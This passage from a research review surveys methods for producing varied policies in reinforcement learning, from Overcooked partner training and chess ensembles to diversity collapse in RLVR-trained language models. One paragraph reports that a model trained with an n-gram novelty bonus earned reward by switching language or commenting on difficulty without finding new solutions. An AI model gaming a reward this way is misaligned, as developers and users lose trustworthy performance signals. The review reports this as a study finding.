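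Some of the suggested alternatives look odd. In some states, very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors counted as nearly equivalent to giving nothing. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that the outcome would be similar either way. The records may also be insufficient to separate the effect of the treatment from the severity of the illness, because mostly the sickest patients receive such doses. A doctor would have to notice this, since both options are listed as acceptable.

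One of the researchers, a critical care physician, helped define the doses and interpret the results, but there was no trial with clinicians. It is therefore unknown whether doctors would choose well from such lists, or how much time the extra choice would take.

Masood and Doshi-Velez point out that some actions work only in combination. A long course of therapy may be as good as surgery if the patient completes it, but not if the doctor switches treatment halfway. A list of actions that has to be safe in every combination may therefore exclude the therapy, while a set of whole policies can include it, provided that the doctor keeps to the plan.

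### Cooking with strangers

Researchers test how well agents work with people in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and deliver as many dishes as they can. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), agents trained without human data did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with a model of a human player.

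A range of strategies can serve people better partly because agents that train together settle on arbitrary conventions. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass if both step to their left or both step to their right. An agent that has only trained with copies of itself learns one convention and never has to cope with the other.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, use a population of partners to prevent this. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has two stages:

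1. Train 32 agents separately, each with a copy of itself and its own random seed. Save three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained.
2. Train one new agent to cooperate with all 96 saved partners, which no longer learn.

The new agent has to adapt to its partners because they can't adapt. The population is needed only during training, so the person who later plays with the agent doesn't choose from a set of policies, and the developer has only one policy to check before release.

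Most of these partners are worse than the best available, which would be a drawback in a set of treatments. Here it is an advantage. The table shows the average number of deliveries with three kinds of unfamiliar partner, depending on who the agent had trained with:

| Partner in the test | All 96 versions | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained partners with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
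| Model of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Skilled agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Training with weaker partners helped even when the test partner was skilled. Varying the random seeds and network designs did not make up for leaving weaker partners out.

The researchers then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with different agents in five kitchens. Teams with an FCP agent delivered significantly more dishes overall than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a model of human play. People also preferred FCP to every alternative. Leaving earlier versions of the partners out of training lowered the score with people too. These results are good evidence that training with a varied population of partners can produce a more helpful agent.

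A population can still lack the behaviour that a particular person prefers. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so every partner trained for reward learns to make onion soup. If a person dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes, the FCP agent spoils their plan. The training population would need partners that make tomato soup, even though they earn less of the game's reward.

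Other methods deliberately search for different conventions instead of relying on random seeds. In the user study in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and only the agent from the paper's own method, CoMeDi, scored higher. The result was only just significant (p = 0.045). Further analysis suggested that participants followed several conventions, so the agent didn't succeed by finding one that everyone uses.

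### Varied partners or varied kitchens?

Training a population for every new kitchen takes a lot of computation, and the resulting agent may be useless in the next one. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead train an agent only with a copy of itself, but in kitchens that a program generates at random, with up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ possible layouts.

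The researchers argue that training in many kitchens prepares an agent for new people because the agent has to learn the steps of the task and general habits such as staying out of its partner's way. A fixed routine, such as "move to the third cell from the left", works only in one kitchen.

They first tested this in a small game where two agents have to reach different goal squares. Agents trained separately on one fixed layout often failed together, because each had learned its own convention about who goes where. An agent trained on random layouts did well with new partners, even on the fixed layout, which it had never seen. It scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for perfect adaptation.

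In Overcooked, agents trained with FCP and E3T scored zero on 100 new kitchens. E3T trains an agent with a partially random partner and teaches it to predict what the partner will do. The agent trained on varied kitchens could cook in the new ones. However, the FCP and E3T agents had each practised in only one kitchen, so this result shows that training with varied partners does not prepare an agent for a new layout.

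The study with people is a fairer test of cooperation. Eighty participants played in two difficult kitchens, 40 in each. Although the new agent, unlike FCP and E3T, had not trained in those kitchens, it scored significantly higher than FCP, but lower than E3T.

The participants' ratings did not match the scores. On average, they rated the new agent best for adapting to them, coordination and enjoyment, and least frustrating. It also bumped into people less often. A version with extra practice in the test kitchen got significantly better ratings than E3T. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to a person will also go along with a poor plan, which lowers the score. Developers therefore have to decide whether to judge an agent by how much soup the team delivers or by how much people like working with it.

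These results suggest that varied tasks can prepare an agent for new people better than FCP's varied partners do. They don't show that varying tasks is better than varying partners in general, because E3T, which also varies its partner's behaviour, had the highest score in the kitchens it was trained in. Jha and colleagues left combining varied kitchens with other training methods for future work. Extra training in one kitchen made their agent worse in unfamiliar ones, so a developer may have to choose between performance in a known kitchen and performance in new ones.

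### Why rock-paper-scissors needs three strategies

In some competitive games, no single strategy is best. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so an opponent who knows a player always throws rock can win every time. Such games are called non-transitive. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C, and a player can use the strongest strategy.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. A population of three specialists, one drawn at random each round, averages zero against any opponent. Without the scissors specialist, the best remaining mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper, and an opponent who always throws paper gains a third of a point per round on average. A developer who tested only against rock players would rate scissors the worst of the three and remove it.

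A single policy that throws at random would do as well as the three specialists. Separate policies are more useful when each strategy is a long plan that takes skill to carry out. Either way, the strategy for each round is chosen at random, which keeps the opponent from preparing. Nobody can pick the best strategy for the round because the opponent's choice is still hidden.

In *Pick Your Battles*, Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) distinguish three uses for a varied population of game-playing agents: playing the game, serving as training opponents for other agents, and testing how good other agents are. A varied set of test opponents gave more accurate estimates of the strength of 90 populations than a uniform set. Varied populations also tended to play better in the simple games.

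Garnelo and colleagues obtained variety by controlling which agents trained against each other. If every agent trains against every other, they all have the same aim and tend to adopt the same strategy. If A trains against B, B against C and C against A, each can specialise. This arrangement worked well in a version of rock-paper-scissors, but less well in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing up resources, which has a richer structure. Garnelo and colleagues warn that methods developed in simple games may fail in complex ones such as StarCraft.

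Giving agents different attitudes to risk can also produce varied opponents. *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-Based Self-Play* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives each agent a risk level τ between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the difference between the outcome and the agent's expectation by τ when the outcome is better than expected, and by 1 − τ when it is worse. An even chance of +1 or −1 then has a value of 2τ − 1. A bold agent (τ = 0.8) values this gamble at 0.6, a neutral one (τ = 0.5) at 0, and a cautious one (τ = 0.2) at −0.6.

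On a small grid with water and a strong wind, cautious agents took a long way round to the flag, neutral agents took a middle route, and bold agents walked along the water's edge. With the risk parameter τ set to 0.1, the agent was so cautious that it did not always reach the flag. In competitive games, training a population of agents with different risk levels gave results comparable to or better than those of other methods. Varying the risk level lets a developer produce different styles without defining a distance between policies.

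### A team of chess players

Even a chess program that plays better than any human has blind spots, and another program of similar strength may not share them. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) give this as their reason for wanting several styles of play. The argument from rock-paper-scissors doesn't explain why a chess program would need several styles, because chess seems to be largely transitive.

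They trained a team of ten players based on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The set-up is much like DOMiNO's: the ten share one network, player 0 trains only to win, and each of the others also gets a reward for differing from the most similar player. Here the difference lies in which squares their pieces occupy on average, and the reward is multiplied by

1 − (d/ℓ)³

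where d is the current difference between the two players and ℓ is the difference the researchers want. At half of that distance the factor is 0.875, at the full distance it is zero, and beyond it becomes negative and pulls the players back together. The team and an ordinary AlphaZero trained on the same number of games.

A program chooses which player to trust. For a puzzle, all ten players search for a move, and each search produces an estimate of how good the position is. The best rule was to take the players whose estimates were close to the highest and pick the one with the lowest estimate among them, to guard against overconfidence. This takes ten searches instead of one. Picking a player before searching did no better than using player 0 alone.

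After full training, this rule solved 9.16% more puzzles than player 0 on a set of 200 that chess enthusiasts had collected because they were hard for computers. On the other four sets, the difference ranged from −0.61% to 1.67%. In a smaller experiment with a different set, the varied team did better than player 0 did with several searches, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain.

The researchers also played matches against ordinary AlphaZero from 74 openings. Elo is the standard rating scale for chess.

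| Who plays for the team | Win rate | Elo advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 in every opening | 54.25% | 29.6 |
| The player with the best record in that opening | 57.18% | 50.3 |
| The best player with hindsight | 58.6% | 60.3 |

Player 0 alone accounts for more than half of the 50-point advantage. It probably benefited from training against varied opponents. Choosing a player for each opening added about 21 points. A developer who kept only player 0 would lose those points, because it was the strongest player overall but not the best in any one opening.

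But to pick a player for one game, the researchers used each player's average score in 499 other games from the same opening against the same opponent. Nobody would have such records for a new opponent.

Variety is a weak substitute for practice on the right kind of puzzle, though it can help when developers can't foresee what kind that is. One set of puzzles contains 53 positions, many named after the physicist Roger Penrose, that are easy for people to judge but confuse chess programs. With a shorter training run, ordinary AlphaZero solved 3.64% of them. When it practised on some of these positions, without being told the answers, it solved 88.24% of the others. Choosing among the varied players, with the same shorter training, solved only 2.94% more than player 0.

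### Opponents with different styles

A game designer may want a range of strategies because players enjoy variety. Most fighting games offer computer opponents that differ only in difficulty. Human opponents of equal skill can fight very differently; for example, one may keep their distance while another attacks at once. Halina and Guzdial (2022), in *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI*, tried to train opponents of similar skill but different styles, so that a designer or player could choose among them.

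Halina and Guzdial's method, Brisket, first trains three agents with DIAYN's reward, except that the discriminator sees the action as well as the state. It then trains each agent separately to win. They named the agents for how they fought. Combo chains fast moves together, Rushdown charges in and keeps attacking, and Sweeper uses a low kick almost all the time. For comparison, they trained three more agents with hand-written rewards meant to encourage different styles. All three ended up relying on the same uppercut and projectiles.

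In 10,000 random situations, any two of the Brisket agents chose different actions at least 84% of the time. But they were not equally skilled. In a tournament among all six agents, their records were:

| Agent | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combo | 42 | 8 | 0 |
| Sweeper | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Rushdown | 18 | 27 | 5 |

Combo won all 20 of its matches against the other two, so a player who chose a style from this set would also be choosing a difficulty. The designer could probably reduce the difference in difficulty by saving several versions of each agent during training and keeping those with similar win rates. Halina and Guzdial instead kept the highest-scoring version of each.

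No people played against the agents, so the study doesn't show whether players would find them equally hard, recognise their styles or enjoy the variety. An agent that has learned to beat other programs may also have a simple weakness that a person could find in a few minutes.

### Teams whose members differ

A football team needs different strategies at the same time, such as a goalkeeper's and a striker's. All the players take part in every match, so a bad policy affects the team, whereas a bad policy among several that people choose from does no harm if nobody picks it. The team's variety also doesn't provide spare policies, because the striker may not be able to replace a goalkeeper that breaks down.

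Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied how much the members of a team should differ. Many methods give all members the same policy because this speeds up training. Bettini and colleagues instead add an individual part to the shared policy:

player's action = shared part + (target diversity / current diversity) × individual part

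Diversity here is the average distance between the actions two players would take in the same situation. If it is currently 0.5 and the target is 0.2, the formula multiplies each player's individual part by 0.4. A target of zero removes the individual parts, so all players follow the same rule.

In simulated football where all players had identical bodies, uniform teams often chased the ball together. Varied teams learned to pass, and in five-a-side matches one player became a goalkeeper. In 10,000 matches between the best team of each kind, the varied team won 50.6%. Matches could also end without a goal, so its lead was larger than 50.6% to 49.4%. Both teams had trained only against the same hand-written opponent, so the varied team also coped better with an unfamiliar one.

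More variety was not always better. For two-player teams that could not kick, a diversity target of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5. Five-player teams that could kick failed to learn the task when the researchers put no limit on the differences between players, apparently because the players no longer shared basic skills. The right amount of variety changed with team size and the available actions, so a developer has to find it by experiment.

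Agents that share one policy can also take different roles if the policy receives each agent's identity as an input. Bettini and colleagues tested this in a task where four agents had to find food at the ends of four corridors. When the agents were identical, all four went the same way. Giving each agent a number as an extra input let the shared policy send them in different directions. This helped, but they still learned more slowly and found less food than agents whose policies were forced to differ enough.

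## Does the case hold for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A single language model can partly replace a population, because it can answer the same question in many ways. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network's rule for giving each possible token a probability. A program usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, so two attempts at a maths problem may take different routes.

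Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and an attempt typically earns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes successful attempts more likely. If the model already uses one correct method more often than another, training reinforces that method more often. The rarer method may disappear even though it would have earned the same reward.

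### Better at one attempt, worse at a hundred

Researchers measure what a model can solve with repeated attempts by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. This is the same arithmetic as for a set of gaits of which at least one must still work.

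Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treats a model as a mixture of strategies that it uses across many problems. Suppose a model has two strategies, algebra and drawing a diagram. Out of ten problems, eight can be solved only with algebra and two only with a diagram, and the right strategy always works. The model can't distinguish the two kinds of problem. It uses algebra 60% of the time before training and 99% of the time after.

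| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 81.9% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 92.7% |

Training improves results when the model gets one attempt at each problem, but worsens them when it gets ten. On the two diagram problems, training cut the chance of success per attempt from 40% to 1%.

In Liu's model, training multiplies the weight of each strategy by exp(τf), where f is the share of problems the strategy solves and τ is the amount of training. With f at 0.8 for algebra and 0.2 for diagrams, a τ of about 7 produces the shift in the table. Liu proves that if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, any change of mixture that raises pass@1 must make some problem harder to solve. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, pass@1 can rise without making any problem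 harder to solve.

The theorem assumes that the strategies and their success rates are fixed, but a real model might get better at algebra or learn to recognise when a diagram would help. Liu shows that the loss disappears if training can adjust the policy for each problem separately. The paper's broader conclusion, that reinforcement learning cannot expand the range of problems a model can solve, therefore depends a good deal on the theory's simplifying assumptions.

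A high pass@k is also useful only to someone who can pick out the right attempt. A programmer with good tests can do this, but a student with a hundred conflicting answers to a maths problem may not be able to.

### Does reward training narrow what a model can solve?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

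Lucky guesses could produce this result, since a model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved on an easy test. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also made the trained model's sampling as random as the original's, and it still solved fewer problems than the original at high k.

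Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't teach it new ones. On one competition test, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although this check covered only two problems. Distillation from a stronger teacher did widen the range of problems that a model could solve.

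Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k often falls at high k but dispute the explanation. During training, the model usually makes about eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated chance of success per attempt, p, is 1/8, and the estimated pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, or almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it continues to concentrate the model's answers. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model four times as long, average pass@1 on two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

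They then followed the problems that the original model had failed 256 times out of 256. Some became solvable during training, though the model stopped solving a larger number of others that it could solve before. The newly solved problems are evidence against the claim that RLVR adds nothing, but they don't quite prove a new ability, because a problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256. Training may have raised the model's chance of finding the solution from very low to fairly high, which is a gain for users but perhaps not a new strategy.

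Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), trains mostly on problems with few or no successes. GRPO, shown in the table, is a common RLVR algorithm.

| | MATH-500: pass@1 | MATH-500: pass@256 | AIME 2025: pass@1 | AIME 2025: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| BBG | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

BBG succeeds slightly less often on the first attempt but avoids the loss at 256 attempts. AIME has only 30 problems, so BBG's ten-point gain there is three problems.

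Other papers also suggest that better training might prevent the loss. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends concentrating answers on easy problems and preserving variety on borderline ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its starting point.

The loss at high k seems to be a common but avoidable result of ordinary RLVR. But the experiments by Yue, Chen and their colleagues used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how much variety the leading models of late 2026 have lost. Pass@k is also an indirect measure of variety. A model that can solve a problem in five ways has the same pass@k as a model that can solve it in only one, if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is the same for both.

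### Is time always a river?

Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no single right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended questions. They turned every answer into an embedding, a vector that reflects its meaning, and compared the vectors. Answers to the same question from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For answers from different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group of answers was about a weaver.

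Different models can therefore be poor substitutes for a varied population. But the comparison does not show that reward training caused the similarity, because the models may have learned from much the same text or from each other's output.

A similarity of 0.8 is also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues give random pairs of answers as a reference, with similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead examines pairs that answer the same question with different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and one that describes it as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs behind Jiang's finding did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but two answers can score high just because they share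 a topic and style.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time question with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%. Most of the remaining variety came from five models that tended to list several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. The river is an ancient metaphor, and people might choose it nearly as often, but neither study has a human comparison group.

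Their attempt to get more variety by rewording the prompt shows why embeddings are a risky measure. Telling the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery more than doubled one embedding-based measure of variety across the pooled answers, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. The most common idea became less dominant, so the new prompt changed more than the vocabulary, but the ideas changed much less than the embedding measure suggests.

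### Paying for answers that are both good and different

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, provide more direct evidence about reward training, because they counted distinct answers before and after it. They also propose a method, DARLING, that makes an answer's reward depend on the other answers to the same question:

reward = quality × difference

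A classifier trained on human judgements groups answers that mean the same thing. An answer's difference is the share of the other answers that fall outside its group, and its reward is its quality multiplied by its difference. In the paper's example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its difference is 2/3, while the remaining jokes each have a difference of 1. If one of the pun jokes has a quality of 0.9 and one of the remaining jokes has a quality of 0.7, the pun joke earns 0.6 and the less polished joke earns 0.7. The advantage of multiplying is that an original joke with a quality of zero still earns nothing.

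The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

| | Win rate | Distinct answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Training for quality alone removed more than half of the distinct answers, while DARLING kept them and improved quality. With a 70-billion-parameter model, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 2.31, and DARLING raised it to 4.26. Asked four times for a shop that sells leather wallets, the larger model had answered "Amazon" every time. After training with DARLING, it named three different shops in four answers.

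On mathematics problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached an average pass@1 of 26.9% with DARLING and 23.4% with GRPO. With 128 attempts, it averaged 61.0% with DARLING and 53.4% with GRPO. The untrained model averaged 50.2% with 128 attempts, so even ordinary training with GRPO did not lower that average.

Li and colleagues then replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that no other attempt contained. On open-ended questions this gave 3.59 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 for DARLING. In mathematics, pass@1 fell slightly below GRPO's, and the model often earned the bonus by switching to another language or commenting on the problem's difficulty. Like the random movements of the idle footballer, these changes added variety without producing a different solution.

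The mathematics classifier is less well grounded than the one for jokes because it learned from another language model's judgements of which solutions were equivalent. The higher pass@128 is therefore better evidence of useful variety than the classifier's groups. It is uncertain whether a mathematician would regard those groups as distinct methods.

### Five writers, one way of solving

Hedayatian and colleagues applied RePPO, their method of pushing the members of a population apart, to two small language models. The five members of each population shared one network, and each had its own small set of extra weights. The descriptors measured how much a correct solution used Python code, explicit checking, mathematical typesetting and list-style formatting.

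| Model and training | pass@1 | Kinds of behaviour (Vendi Score) | Classifier names the right member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, separate | 42.3% | 1.04 | 41% |
| Qwen3, RePPO | 41.3% | 1.85 | 82% |
| Granite, separate | 56.0% | 1.03 | 53% |
| Granite, RePPO | 55.0% | 2.57 | 81% |

Random guessing would identify the right member 20% of the time. RePPO produced members with clearly different habits while lowering accuracy by one percentage point. Instructing the untrained Qwen3 to write in different styles lowered its accuracy more, from 32.0% to about 27.5%, and barely changed how it wrote.

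But the varied population solved no more problems than the separately trained one, and Hedayatian and colleagues say the differences are mostly in presentation. A person could probably tell a solution with Python code from one in plain prose at a glance, although the researchers tested this only with a program. Such variety could suit readers who prefer one format, but it gives them no second method to try when the first fails. Checking intermediate results more often is perhaps the closest of the four habits to a strategy.

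### New instructions for an agent that is stuck

A developer can also vary a language model's behaviour by changing its instructions, without changing its weights. In *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an archive of instruction sets for an agent that carries objects through a simulated house, with GPT-4 as its planner. Each set has rules for gathering information, judging progress, choosing actions and responding to repeated failure.

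The search recombines and rewrites these rules, then keeps the best rule set in each cell of a MAP-Elites-style grid. The grid's two descriptors are the share of actions that gather information and how consistently the actions advance the task rather than undo or repeat earlier work.

In use, the agent follows one set of instructions at a time. If it makes no progress for ten steps, the system returns the simulation to the last milestone and switches to the untried set that is furthest away on the two descriptors. Every version had a limit of 2,000 steps:

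| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| No switching | 0.31 |
| Switching to a set chosen by quality or at random | 0.41 |
| Switching to the most different set | 0.47 |

The rise from 0.31 to 0.41 could come largely from extra attempts. An agent that switches also returns to a milestone and tries again, and a second try with the same instructions might work because GPT-4 happens to plan differently. The experiment has no version that goes back and retries with unchanged instructions, so it can't separate the effect of switching from the effect of retrying.

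The rise from 0.41 to 0.47 is better evidence for variety, since both versions can go back and try again. It suggests that, after a failure, choosing a set of instructions unlike the failed one works better than choosing a set for its general quality. A smaller test in visual navigation again compared recovery with no recovery, and success rose from 35.2% to 37.3% of 1,839 episodes. Both tests took place in simulation, and a real robot cannot return to the last milestone after dropping a plate.

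These instructions are ordinary sentences, so they are far easier to read than a network's weights. The whole policy is still not readable, because it depends on how GPT-4 applies each rule in a particular room, and nobody could work out the agent's next action by hand. Its behaviour may be easier to recognise. In one episode that Xu and colleagues map from above, the agent without the archive wandered through distant rooms and repeated its detours, while the agent that switched delivered nearby objects first and explored farther away later. An observer could name that strategy from the map, but the researchers picked this single example, and two sets of instructions from different cells of the archive need not produce such visibly different behaviour.
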